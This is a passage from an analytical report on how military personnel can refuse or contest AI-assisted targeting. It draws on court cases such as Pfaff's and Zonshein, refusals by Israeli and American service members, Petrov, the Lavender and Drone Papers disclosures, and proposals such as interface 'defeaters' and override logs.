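The Supreme Court of Israel assumed that the state may harm someone's conscience only if substantial harm to the public interest is otherwise almost certain. It held that a reasonable minister could conclude that this standard was met. The judgment gives no estimate of how many people would refuse, which weakens its argument because the argument depends heavily on numbers. The worry about political division also applies less to refusing a method than to refusing a war, because people who strongly support a war may still object to approving unchecked names. But the army would still have to distinguish an officer who distrusts the program from one who opposes the war and cites the program as a reason.

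The judges noted that most democracies that exempt pacifists do not exempt selective objectors. The Netherlands and Australia were exceptions. Australian law exempts people who can't in conscience take part in "a particular war or particular warlike operations". Those words could cover one campaign, but they less clearly cover a method of warfare. Australia has not conscripted anyone since it adopted the exemption in 1992, so there is no evidence of how it would work in wartime.

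International bodies have been more sympathetic to objectors. The UN Commission on Human Rights, quoted in Lubell's *Selective Conscientious Objection in International Law*, traced conscientious objection to "principles and reasons of conscience". That phrase describes objection to one war as easily as objection to all wars. After the *Zonshein* ruling, the UN Human Rights Committee remained concerned about Israel's criteria and about how often military judicial officers decided against individual objectors.

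### Major Pfaff and the army's software

The closest precedent for refusing to work on a targeting program is Florian Pfaff, a German army major who worked on SASPF, a software project meant to make the armed forces more efficient. When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, he declined to contribute even indirectly to the war, according to *HU macht Radio*, a broadcast by the German civil-liberties group Humanistische Union. He believed the invasion violated international law. Germany had stayed out of the fighting, but it let American and British forces use its airspace and their bases on its territory.

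Besides stopping work, Pfaff spoke to his superior, a chaplain, the unit's doctor and the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces. Hebeler writes in *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*, a legal commentary on the case, that Pfaff wanted other people's arguments to find out whether he was completely wrong. His superior couldn't rule out that the software would support German involvement in the war, and wouldn't comment on whether the war was legal.

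Pfaff also spent a week under psychiatric examination in a military hospital, where doctors found nothing wrong with him. The World Socialist Web Site (2005), a partisan source, reports that the unit's doctor arranged the examination and compares it to the Stalinist treatment of dissidents. Hebeler writes that Pfaff wanted the examination himself. Both accounts may be partly right, since a doctor can suggest an examination that the patient then requests.

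A legal adviser threatened Pfaff with demotion and dishonourable discharge. When Pfaff questioned the legality of the war, the adviser consulted the defence ministry. According to the World Socialist Web Site, the ministry cited Germany's obligations to NATO and called it "an open question" whether military action needed another UN resolution. Pfaff's superiors then ordered him to continue with the software. Narr (2006), in *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden und der Freiheit zum Ungehorsam*, a campaign brochure with long extracts from the judgment, reports that Pfaff refused orders twice in April 2003.

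In February 2004 a military court demoted him to captain (Deutsche Welle, *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance*). He appealed, and so did the attorney for the armed forces, who wanted him expelled from the army. On 21 June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him. The judges restored his rank and held that he had a right to object even though he had never applied for conscientious-objector status (JURIST, *German court accepts soldier's anti-Iraq war defense to not following orders*, 2005).

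The judgment rests on Article 4 of the German constitution, which makes freedom of conscience inviolable. Under the established German definition, a decision of conscience is a serious moral decision about good and evil that a person experiences as binding and could not violate without grave distress. To determine whether Pfaff had made one, the judges considered his words and actions, his credibility, and his readiness to accept the consequences. Schultz points out in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?* that this test does not depend on whether the decision is right.

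The judges spent almost 30 pages on the Iraq war and found "grave concerns" about its legality. Hebeler criticises them for this, because under their own test they only needed to know that Pfaff's doubts were sincere and not far-fetched. Other lawyers he cites thought Pfaff had shown only legal doubts and no crisis of conscience. The court answered that Pfaff had come to see international law as an ethical minimum, so for him breaking it was also morally wrong.

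The right to refuse has limits, because the constitution also gives the defence minister command of the armed forces. The court balanced the two by imposing duties on both soldiers and their superiors. A soldier must raise a conflict of conscience as soon as possible, not at an inopportune moment, and press for a solution. Superiors must take the conflict seriously and tell the soldier as much as they can about the relevant facts. If it remains unresolved, they must offer the soldier an alternative task compatible with the soldier's conscience.

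Pfaff's superiors failed to give him a full account of the legal questions because they thought it wasn't their job. Hebeler concludes that Pfaff won because of bad personnel management, since apparently nobody had considered moving him to other work. If so, the ruling protects refusers less than it first seems to, because there might have been no case if the army had offered him such a move.

### What the Pfaff ruling means for targeting

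Pfaff objected to the war, and to the software only because it might support the war. Schultz describes it as software for a weapons system, though the German forces use SASPF mainly for logistics, personnel and accounts. Either way, nobody used it to select people for attack. An engineer who maintains a model that scores people is much closer to the killing than Pfaff was, and might more easily convince judges that she faces a serious moral conflict.

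The judgment also gives some support to refusing a method. In a passage that Narr reprints, it quotes a 1992 decision by the same court, which says that a soldier may reconsider his attitude to using armed force by particular means for a particular purpose, and may ask himself what he would do if ordered to help use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The passage adds that conscience can outweigh an order in some circumstances.

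The comparison is limited because a treaty bans chemical weapons but none bans scoring software. But German judges assess how serious a decision of conscience is, not whether it is correct, so an officer wouldn't have to prove that such software is as bad as nerve gas. She would have to show that approving people as targets based on unchecked scores violates convictions she can't give up. If she had already approved thousands of names without complaint, she would also need to explain what had changed.

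Germans who refuse all armed service have a separate right to do so. Humanistische Union explains that this right covers every activity directly connected with the use of weapons of war, given current technology. Approving a strike on a screen could therefore well count as armed service, even though the officer never touches a weapon.

The duties the court set out would suit a targeting cell. A reviewer has a much stronger case if she tells her commander before the week's work starts that she won't approve files she hasn't opened, and asks what other checks exist, than if she stops without warning while a pilot waits for an answer. Her commander would then have to tell her how the unit verifies names, as far as secrecy allows. If he can't persuade her, the usual solution is to give her different work. She would no longer have to approve the names, but the people on the list would be no safer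 unless her objection led someone to change the process.

The German defence ministry later sent its legal advisers guidance on soldiers who refuse orders on grounds of conscience. According to Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007), the aim was to minimise the effect on operational readiness while respecting freedom of conscience.

### Refusals by pilots and intelligence officers

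The best-known refusals connected with targeting are Israeli. In *Rise and Kill First* (2018), the journalist Ronen Bergman describes one by an officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In January 2003, after a suicide attack in Tel Aviv, the air force planned to bomb a Fatah building in Gaza and, unusually, asked when people would be inside. The officer concluded that the aim was to kill whoever happened to be there, and he withheld the information. The strike did not go ahead, and the army removed him from his post.

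He could stop the attack because others needed him to tell them when the building was occupied. If software had estimated this from phone signals, nobody would have had to ask him. Automation can therefore remove chances to refuse, even when people still give final approval for the strike.

In September 2003, 27 reserve and active Israeli air force pilots signed a letter refusing to attack populated areas in the occupied territories. The letter followed a July 2002 strike on a house in Gaza, in which a one-ton bomb killed the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh and more than a dozen civilians. The pilots refused only this kind of mission and said they would go on serving in Israel's defence. The air force grounded those who were still flying.

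In September 2014, 43 reservists and veterans of Unit 8200 announced that they would no longer take part in operations against Palestinians. They objected that the unit spied on people with no connection to violence and collected private information that the authorities could use to pressure them into becoming informers. These objections would apply equally to data that a targeting program collects.

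Later letters mostly concerned the war in Gaza as a whole. In April 2025, nearly 1,000 air force reservists and veterans called for the return of the hostages even if this meant ending the war. They didn't refuse to serve, but the military still moved to dismiss the active reservists among them. That June, about 40 intelligence reservists said they would no longer take part in the war.

None of these refusals was directed at an algorithmic tool itself. The intelligence officers who told Abraham about Lavender testified anonymously, which is different from openly refusing a duty. The military might quietly transfer a reviewer who refused to use such a program, and the public might never hear about it.

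### American objectors in 2026

The figures for the wartime rise in American objectors come from two organisations that help objectors, and Raw Story's *'They are scared'* (2026) repeats the figures from MS NOW's report. The Center on Conscience and War normally works with about 50 objectors a year, but it took on roughly 140 from the start of the war in late February to late August. Mike Prysner, who runs the Center's hotline, described a sixfold increase, which fits this rate of about 280 a year.

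The GI Rights Hotline at Quaker House received 429 inquiries in March and 440 in April. It was working with about 30 people who were pursuing applications, compared with five to ten at any one time before the war. These are counts of people who contacted support groups, and some may have contacted more than one. They don't show how many people applied formally or how many applications the armed forces approved.

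Prysner said that objectors used to be mostly junior enlisted troops, but many of the new ones have served for more than ten years, and some are officers up to the rank of major. People at that level are more likely to have seen how commanders choose targets. One objector who thought their orders were illegal opposed strikes on civilian bridges, which superiors had justified as "dual-use" targets serving both civilian and military purposes. The objector complained that the lawyers would "find a way" to approve whatever the president wanted, and that nobody in the chain of command ever refused. Others cited the boat strikes, which had killed more than 210 people.

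Most of these reasons concern particular targets or campaigns, but American law exempts only people who oppose all war. Some applicants may have come to oppose all war because of what they saw in a particular one. Someone who objects only to bombing bridges cannot honestly qualify, so he has a reason to claim falsely that he is a pacifist.

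## Contesting algorithmic targeting from inside the military

An officer who objects to only one kind of strike can't qualify as a conscientious objector, but she may still be able to change how her unit chooses targets. Contestation means questioning, correcting or opposing an algorithm's recommendation, or the system that produced it, while remaining in service. It ranges from ordinary parts of the job, such as asking how old a photograph is, to telling a journalist about a secret program, which can lead to prison.

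### Exit, voice and obedience

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. But the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave. If the three most careful reviewers in a targeting cell transfer out, the cell loses the people most likely to complain.

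Most service members can't resign at will, so voice ought to matter more to them than to civilian employees. But it may carry less weight if Hirschman was right that complaints work better when the organisation fears losing the person who makes them. A commander has little reason to worry about losing a reviewer with three years left to serve, but an engineer nobody can replace is in a stronger position.

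In *On Obedience* (2020), the military ethicist Pauline Shanks Kaurin treats obedience as a matter of judgement and negotiation, which requires a subordinate to think about what an order is for. On this view, a reviewer who sends back a file because its photograph is six years old is obeying well, since her commander presumably wants to hit military targets. The view is harder to apply when the commander knows about the errors and wants a longer target list anyway. Sending the file back then challenges his policy, and she can't present it as helping him carry it out.

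### Nine ways to object

This table runs from the smallest act to the largest and describes the position in the United States.

| Act | Who can do it | What protects them | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the underlying intelligence | Reviewers, lawyers, commanders | It is part of the job | One file |
| Slow the approval | Reviewers, lawyers, commanders | The duty to verify, if they use the time to check | One file, perhaps the schedule |
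| Reject the target | Reviewers, commanders, sometimes pilots | Their authority over that decision | One strike |
| Record dissent | Anyone who handles the file | Little at the time, though the record may help later | What later reviewers and investigators know |
| Go to the legal adviser | Anyone in the unit | The duty to report suspected violations of the laws of war | The advice the commander gets |
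| Report a pattern of errors | Analysts, engineers, reviewers | The same duty, and whistleblower law in some cases | The data, the threshold or the model |
| Seek a new weapons review | Mostly lawyers, commanders and programme managers | Their official role | Whether and how the force may use the system |
| Complain to an inspector general or legislator | Any service member | A federal law against reprisals | Investigations, budgets, laws |
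| Speak to the press | Anyone | Almost nothing if the information is classified | Public knowledge, sometimes policy |

The first three acts can save someone's life within minutes, but a rejection may not last. If the software rescores the city every night, the same man can be back on the list the next day, reviewed by a colleague who doesn't know about the first reviewer's doubt. The first reviewer therefore needs to attach her reason to the record, and the record has to reach the next person. At Minab, an analyst recorded that the site had changed, but in a system that the strike planners never saw.

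A legal adviser can warn the commander but can't veto a strike. The Intercept (2026) reported that Hegseth fired the military's top lawyers. The firings could also make the remaining lawyers more reluctant to object, though nobody has measured this effect.

A weapons review examines the whole system. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal, and American policy also requires legal reviews of weapons. It is less clear whether these rules cover a program that ranks targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want the Pentagon to make these reviews mandatory for decision-support systems. Reviewers could study the threshold, the error rate and the time allowed for each name, which an officer cannot determine from a single file. An officer has good grounds to ask for a new review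 if engineers have retrained the model or the command has moved it from farmland to a city.

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act lets service members take complaints to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and forbids reprisals for doing so lawfully. They may share classified information only with someone cleared to receive it. An inspector general can investigate and recommend changes but can't order the Pentagon to make them. In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that the department had not fully achieved any of the 11 objectives in its plan to reduce civilian harm, and might be failing to comply with a policy that federal law requires. The office recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but the under secretary for policy disagreed that one was necessary, so the recommendation remained unresolved. ProPublica reported that ten Democratic lawmakers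 echoed the findings in a letter to Hegseth. Lawmakers can use such letters to create a public record and pressure officials, but not to stop strikes.

Inspectors can also examine targeting itself. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026) announced a study of whether the command followed the military's six-phase procedure. According to AP's *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military’s boat strikes in Latin America* (2026), the study concerns the boat strikes, and the office gave no date for its results. An officer might also doubt the office's independence, since the Trump administration has fired inspectors general, as Allam reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026).

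### Agency inside the targeting process

In *A choking(?) engine of war*, Danielsson and Ljungkvist (2022) studied targeting in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and found that people kept changing it, even though it was fast, full of rules and dependent on technology. They reject the view, held by some theorists of war, that targeting has become so bureaucratic that the process itself acts rather than the people in it.

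Sometimes military personnel only kept the targeting process going. When the cell that matched aircraft to targets fell behind, it switched from its planned 12-hour shifts to working around the clock. Others kept the process going by skipping a rule. Pilots supporting ground troops struck some targets without a legal review, and a senior legal adviser said that nobody would normally wake him for one. Staff who couldn't keep up with damage assessments relied on mission reports and the weapons used, and assumed from these which targets had been hit.

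A third kind of agency caused friction. Army and air force lawyers disagreed about whether the troops on the ground or the pilot had the final say in identifying a target. Some aircrews, who saw returning with unused bombs as a failure, "went shopping for missions". The fourth kind was open defiance. On about 40 missions, Australian pilots refused to bomb targets that American commanders had assigned, often because of the risk to civilians. One squadron leader said each pilot had made that decision between once and half a dozen times.

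People can evidently act for themselves even in a highly regulated process, but the pilots who went looking for something to bomb were acting for themselves as much as the ones who refused. The refusals also had institutional support. The Australians checked every target the Americans proposed against Australian rules of engagement, and their own commanders sometimes prompted the refusal. A reviewer in a single national chain of command has no such support. Danielsson and Ljungkvist worked from published reports and press accounts and chose examples to illustrate their categories, so they can't show how common each category was.

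### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the bunker that received the warning, had minutes to tell his superiors whether it was real. He reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the system misclassified as missile launches.

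Petrov made his decision because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He still wasn't sure, and later put the odds of a real attack at about fifty-fifty.

Stanislav Petrov kept a false report of an attack from reaching the Soviet leadership at a very tense time, and may have prevented a nuclear war. It is uncertain how likely a war was, because he could not launch anything himself and others would have had to act on his report. The consequences for him were fairly mild. His superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. He got no reward and retired early, though he denied that the army had forced him out.

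Petrov, often cited as proof that a human should be able to overrule the machine, compared its warning with what a real attack would look like and with a second sensor. That is why he did better than the crew of the *Vincennes*, who also overruled a machine, with disastrous results. Someone reviewing a man flagged as a target can do something similar by asking what else would be true if he were a fighter, but only if she can see more than his score. Unlike her, Petrov also had the job of assessing the warning, and his superiors were waiting to hear what he thought.

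### The officers who described Lavender

The six Israeli intelligence officers who told Abraham about Lavender chose the riskiest form of voice, going to the press. Their account led the army to describe the database publicly, though only to deny most of what they had said. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the reports deeply troubled him, and much of the later legal and philosophical debate about targeting software depends on the officers' testimony. There is no public evidence that the army changed how it reviews targets as a result. Abraham's article appeared about six months into the war, too late to help anyone wrongly marked and killed in the first weeks.

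Abraham didn't name the officers, which protected them from prosecution and from the anger of their comrades. Anonymity also made their account less credible and easier for the army to dismiss, because nobody outside could question them or compare their units. Speaking out doesn't cancel an officer's responsibility for the names she approved earlier, though it may be the best thing she can still do about them.

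A later disclosure had a more definite effect. In 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying partly on Israeli intelligence sources, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft then cut off some of its services to an Israeli military unit. This may be because the story reached someone outside the army who had the power to withdraw a service.

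### Daniel Hale's disclosures

Daniel Hale served in the US Air Force as an intelligence analyst and in 2012 helped locate people for drone strikes in Afghanistan. He was in contact with a journalist before he left the service. In 2014, while working for a defence contractor, he printed classified documents and gave some to the journalist, and The Intercept published them in 2015 as "The Drone Papers".

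One set concerned a campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. Over about a year, American airstrikes there killed more than 200 people, 35 of whom were the intended targets. In one five-month period, nearly 90% of the people killed were not the intended targets. Some of them were probably fighters who were with the target, not civilians. But the military counted the unidentified dead as enemies by default, so no one could tell from its figures how many were innocent.

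Hale pleaded guilty to one count under the Espionage Act, and in July 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. The Act has no public-interest defence, so he couldn't have been acquitted by showing that the public needed the information. The judge told him he could have spoken out against the killing of innocent people without taking documents. Prosecutors said some of the documents had appeared in material that the Islamic State circulated to its followers.

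Hale's documents gave the public numbers that officials had kept secret, and a leaked rulebook for the government's terrorist watchlist helped people who were challenging their place on it. It is hard to trace any change in drone policy to him. His case is only partly an example of contestation from inside the military, because he had left the armed forces by the time he took the documents.

### Secrecy and the risk to comrades

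Leaks can get people killed. A fighter who learns that changing phones often raises his targeting score will keep the same phone, and soldiers may die in an attack that the army would otherwise have prevented. A leaker also can't judge the danger well, since one analyst can't know what an enemy will learn by combining her document with others. These are strong reasons to go first to an inspector or legislator with the right clearance.

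However, they apply more to some secrets than to others. Disclosing that reviewers spend 20 seconds on each name tells the public a great deal and gives an enemy little. Publishing a list of monitored phones would help an enemy much more and inform the public much less. The law may punish both disclosures if the information is classified, but the first is much easier to justify morally. A disclosure is easiest to defend when the wrong is serious and continuing, the internal channels have failed or plainly would fail, and the person reveals no more than is needed.

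By that standard, the Lavender officers' account of the review process is easier to justify than Hale's release of whole documents. But a document is better evidence than an anonymous interview. The army could deny the officers' story, while nobody seriously disputed that Hale's documents were real. Fewer people may therefore believe someone who describes only a rule in order to protect their comrades.

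Press coverage can also lead to reform. According to Just Security, the Pentagon adopted its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm after demands from campaigners and damning media reports on airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria. Most of the staff carrying out that plan lost or left their posts within about three years.

### What stops people from objecting

Tempo is the simplest obstacle, because a reviewer with 20 seconds has no time to work out what is wrong with a file, let alone write it down. Quotas add to the pressure, because if a staff must give its commander 50 targets by noon, a colleague has to find a replacement for each one rejected.

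Paperwork can make it easier to agree with a targeting system than to reject its advice. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that when operators must justify departing from that advice at length, disagreement starts to seem exceptional and risky. Suppose approving a name takes 20 seconds and rejecting one takes five minutes of typing. A reviewer who rejects three names out of 30 would spend 15 minutes on those three and nine minutes on the other 27.

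Rank discourages juniors from contradicting a colonel, but even generals can fail to change a decision. In early 2025 Hegseth asked his top commanders whether to cut, shrink or abolish the programme for preventing civilian harm, Rose and Allam reported. Nine chose the option that kept the most staff, and two rejected all the options and asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification". Hegseth gutted the programme anyway, though a defence official said that it would be "dead" without the commanders' objections.

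Classification divides the evidence for a complaint among people who can't easily share what they know. An engineer may know a system's error rate but never see the files on individual targets, while the reviewer who reads those files doesn't know the error rate, so each has only part of the evidence that something is wrong.

Many personnel also never find out what happened after a strike, so they can't report a pattern of mistakes. The Pentagon abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties after 13,629 munitions had been used. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was not allowed to investigate the Minab strike.

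### Screens that give reasons against a target

Design can make objection easier. In one experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist told pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. Of the pilots who used it, 75% obeyed, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Other research they cite found that people over-rely on a machine more often when it recommends an action than when it only supports their analysis. Showing reviewers the evidence before the recommendation may therefore be an easy remedy.

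Jovchevski and colleagues favour two other tools. A "reflection machine" prompts the user with questions, such as whether the evidence has another explanation or what the system may have overlooked. A "defeater" presents a reason to doubt the output. It can challenge the output's basis, such as by warning that the latest image of a site is eight years old, or point to a different conclusion, such as by showing that a flagged man's calls resemble a pharmacist's.

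A defeater is a reason against the target, whereas an ordinary explanation usually gives the reasons for the system's answer. In some studies, explanations didn't reliably stop people from accepting wrong advice, and sometimes made them accept it more often. This may be because an explanation can work as an argument for the target. Defeaters should do better, but no published trial has tested this with officers reviewing strikes. People would also learn to click past warnings if there were too many, and Jovchevski and colleagues admit that reflection machines could become another formality.

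The main objection to friction is that it slows decisions, and a delay can lead to deaths, for example when a rocket crew is about to fire. Jovchevski and colleagues don't propose reflection machines for decisions that people must make within seconds. Most targets on a prepared list can wait, though. Asking a 30-second question about each of 1,000 names would take just over eight hours of work, but asking it only about the 50 files with the oldest evidence would take 25 minutes.

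Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, objects more broadly that putting a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, and can overload people under stress and cause accidents. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the launch better. Kahn is right that more human control isn't always safer. But the Navy knows the computer is better because everyone can see whether the aircraft gets off the deck. An army that doesn't investigate its strikes has no comparable evidence about its targeting software.

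Software can also speed up checking. The Center of Excellence developed an AI assistant to analyse data on civilians near an operation, and in an army exercise it cut the time needed for such assessments by 97%, according to The Intercept. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, but it weakens the claim that protecting civilians must always slow an operation down.

### Logs, protected reporting and training

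Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend keeping logs and a readable record of the system's reasoning so that others can audit its outputs. Logs of overrides would be especially useful for finding patterns. Suppose each of 14 reviewers rejects one proposed target a day because the software has misread a refugee's new phone. Each reviewer would see what looks like an occasional error, but a shared log would show 420 such rejections in a 30-day month. Commanders would have to log approvals in the same detail, or logging would become another reason not to reject a target.

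Skitka and colleagues found that people held accountable for a separate tracking task made more errors than those held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. A reviewer whose superiors ask only how many names she cleared may resemble the first group.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the military to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. This would help victims and investigators find someone who must answer for the engagement. But if the named person is a reviewer who had 20 seconds to check the target, it could create a moral crumple zone, where someone takes the blame for a system they had little control over. It would be fairer to name the commander who sets the pace and decides what checks are required.

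Formal protection for whistleblowers may not be enough. The Intercept reported that Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at the Center of Excellence, lost his job after blowing the whistle on the programme's dismantling. More than 30 of the Center's 40 staff left in the same year, so his case alone doesn't prove reprisal. But he said that those who remain are supposed to "shut up, keep their heads down", and a serving official agreed with his comments. Reporting to someone outside the chain of command would help more if that person could also suspend a system's use until an investigation was finished.

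The evidence for training is suggestive at best, since nobody has shown that training explains why the West Point cadets did better than civilians. Officers could practise objecting in drills, with files that contain known errors and a superior who presses them to approve. Nobody has tested whether this would carry over to a real unit.

### Where American policy stands

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons doesn't cover decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, adds that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. An officer who objects to a ranked list of names therefore can't cite the directive for a rule on how long or how thoroughly someone must review each one, but she can still cite the laws of war and her own command's rules.

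In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). As of February, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

The civilian-harm programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen before the war with Iran. This loss matters for contestation because some of the staff acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes, so that a worried junior officer didn't have to do it alone. In April 2026 the under secretary for policy proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, and Rose and Allam reported in August that a partial revival might come soon. In September, Western governments met at NATO headquarters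 to discuss protecting civilians in war. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States sent no delegation, although it had co-founded the group.
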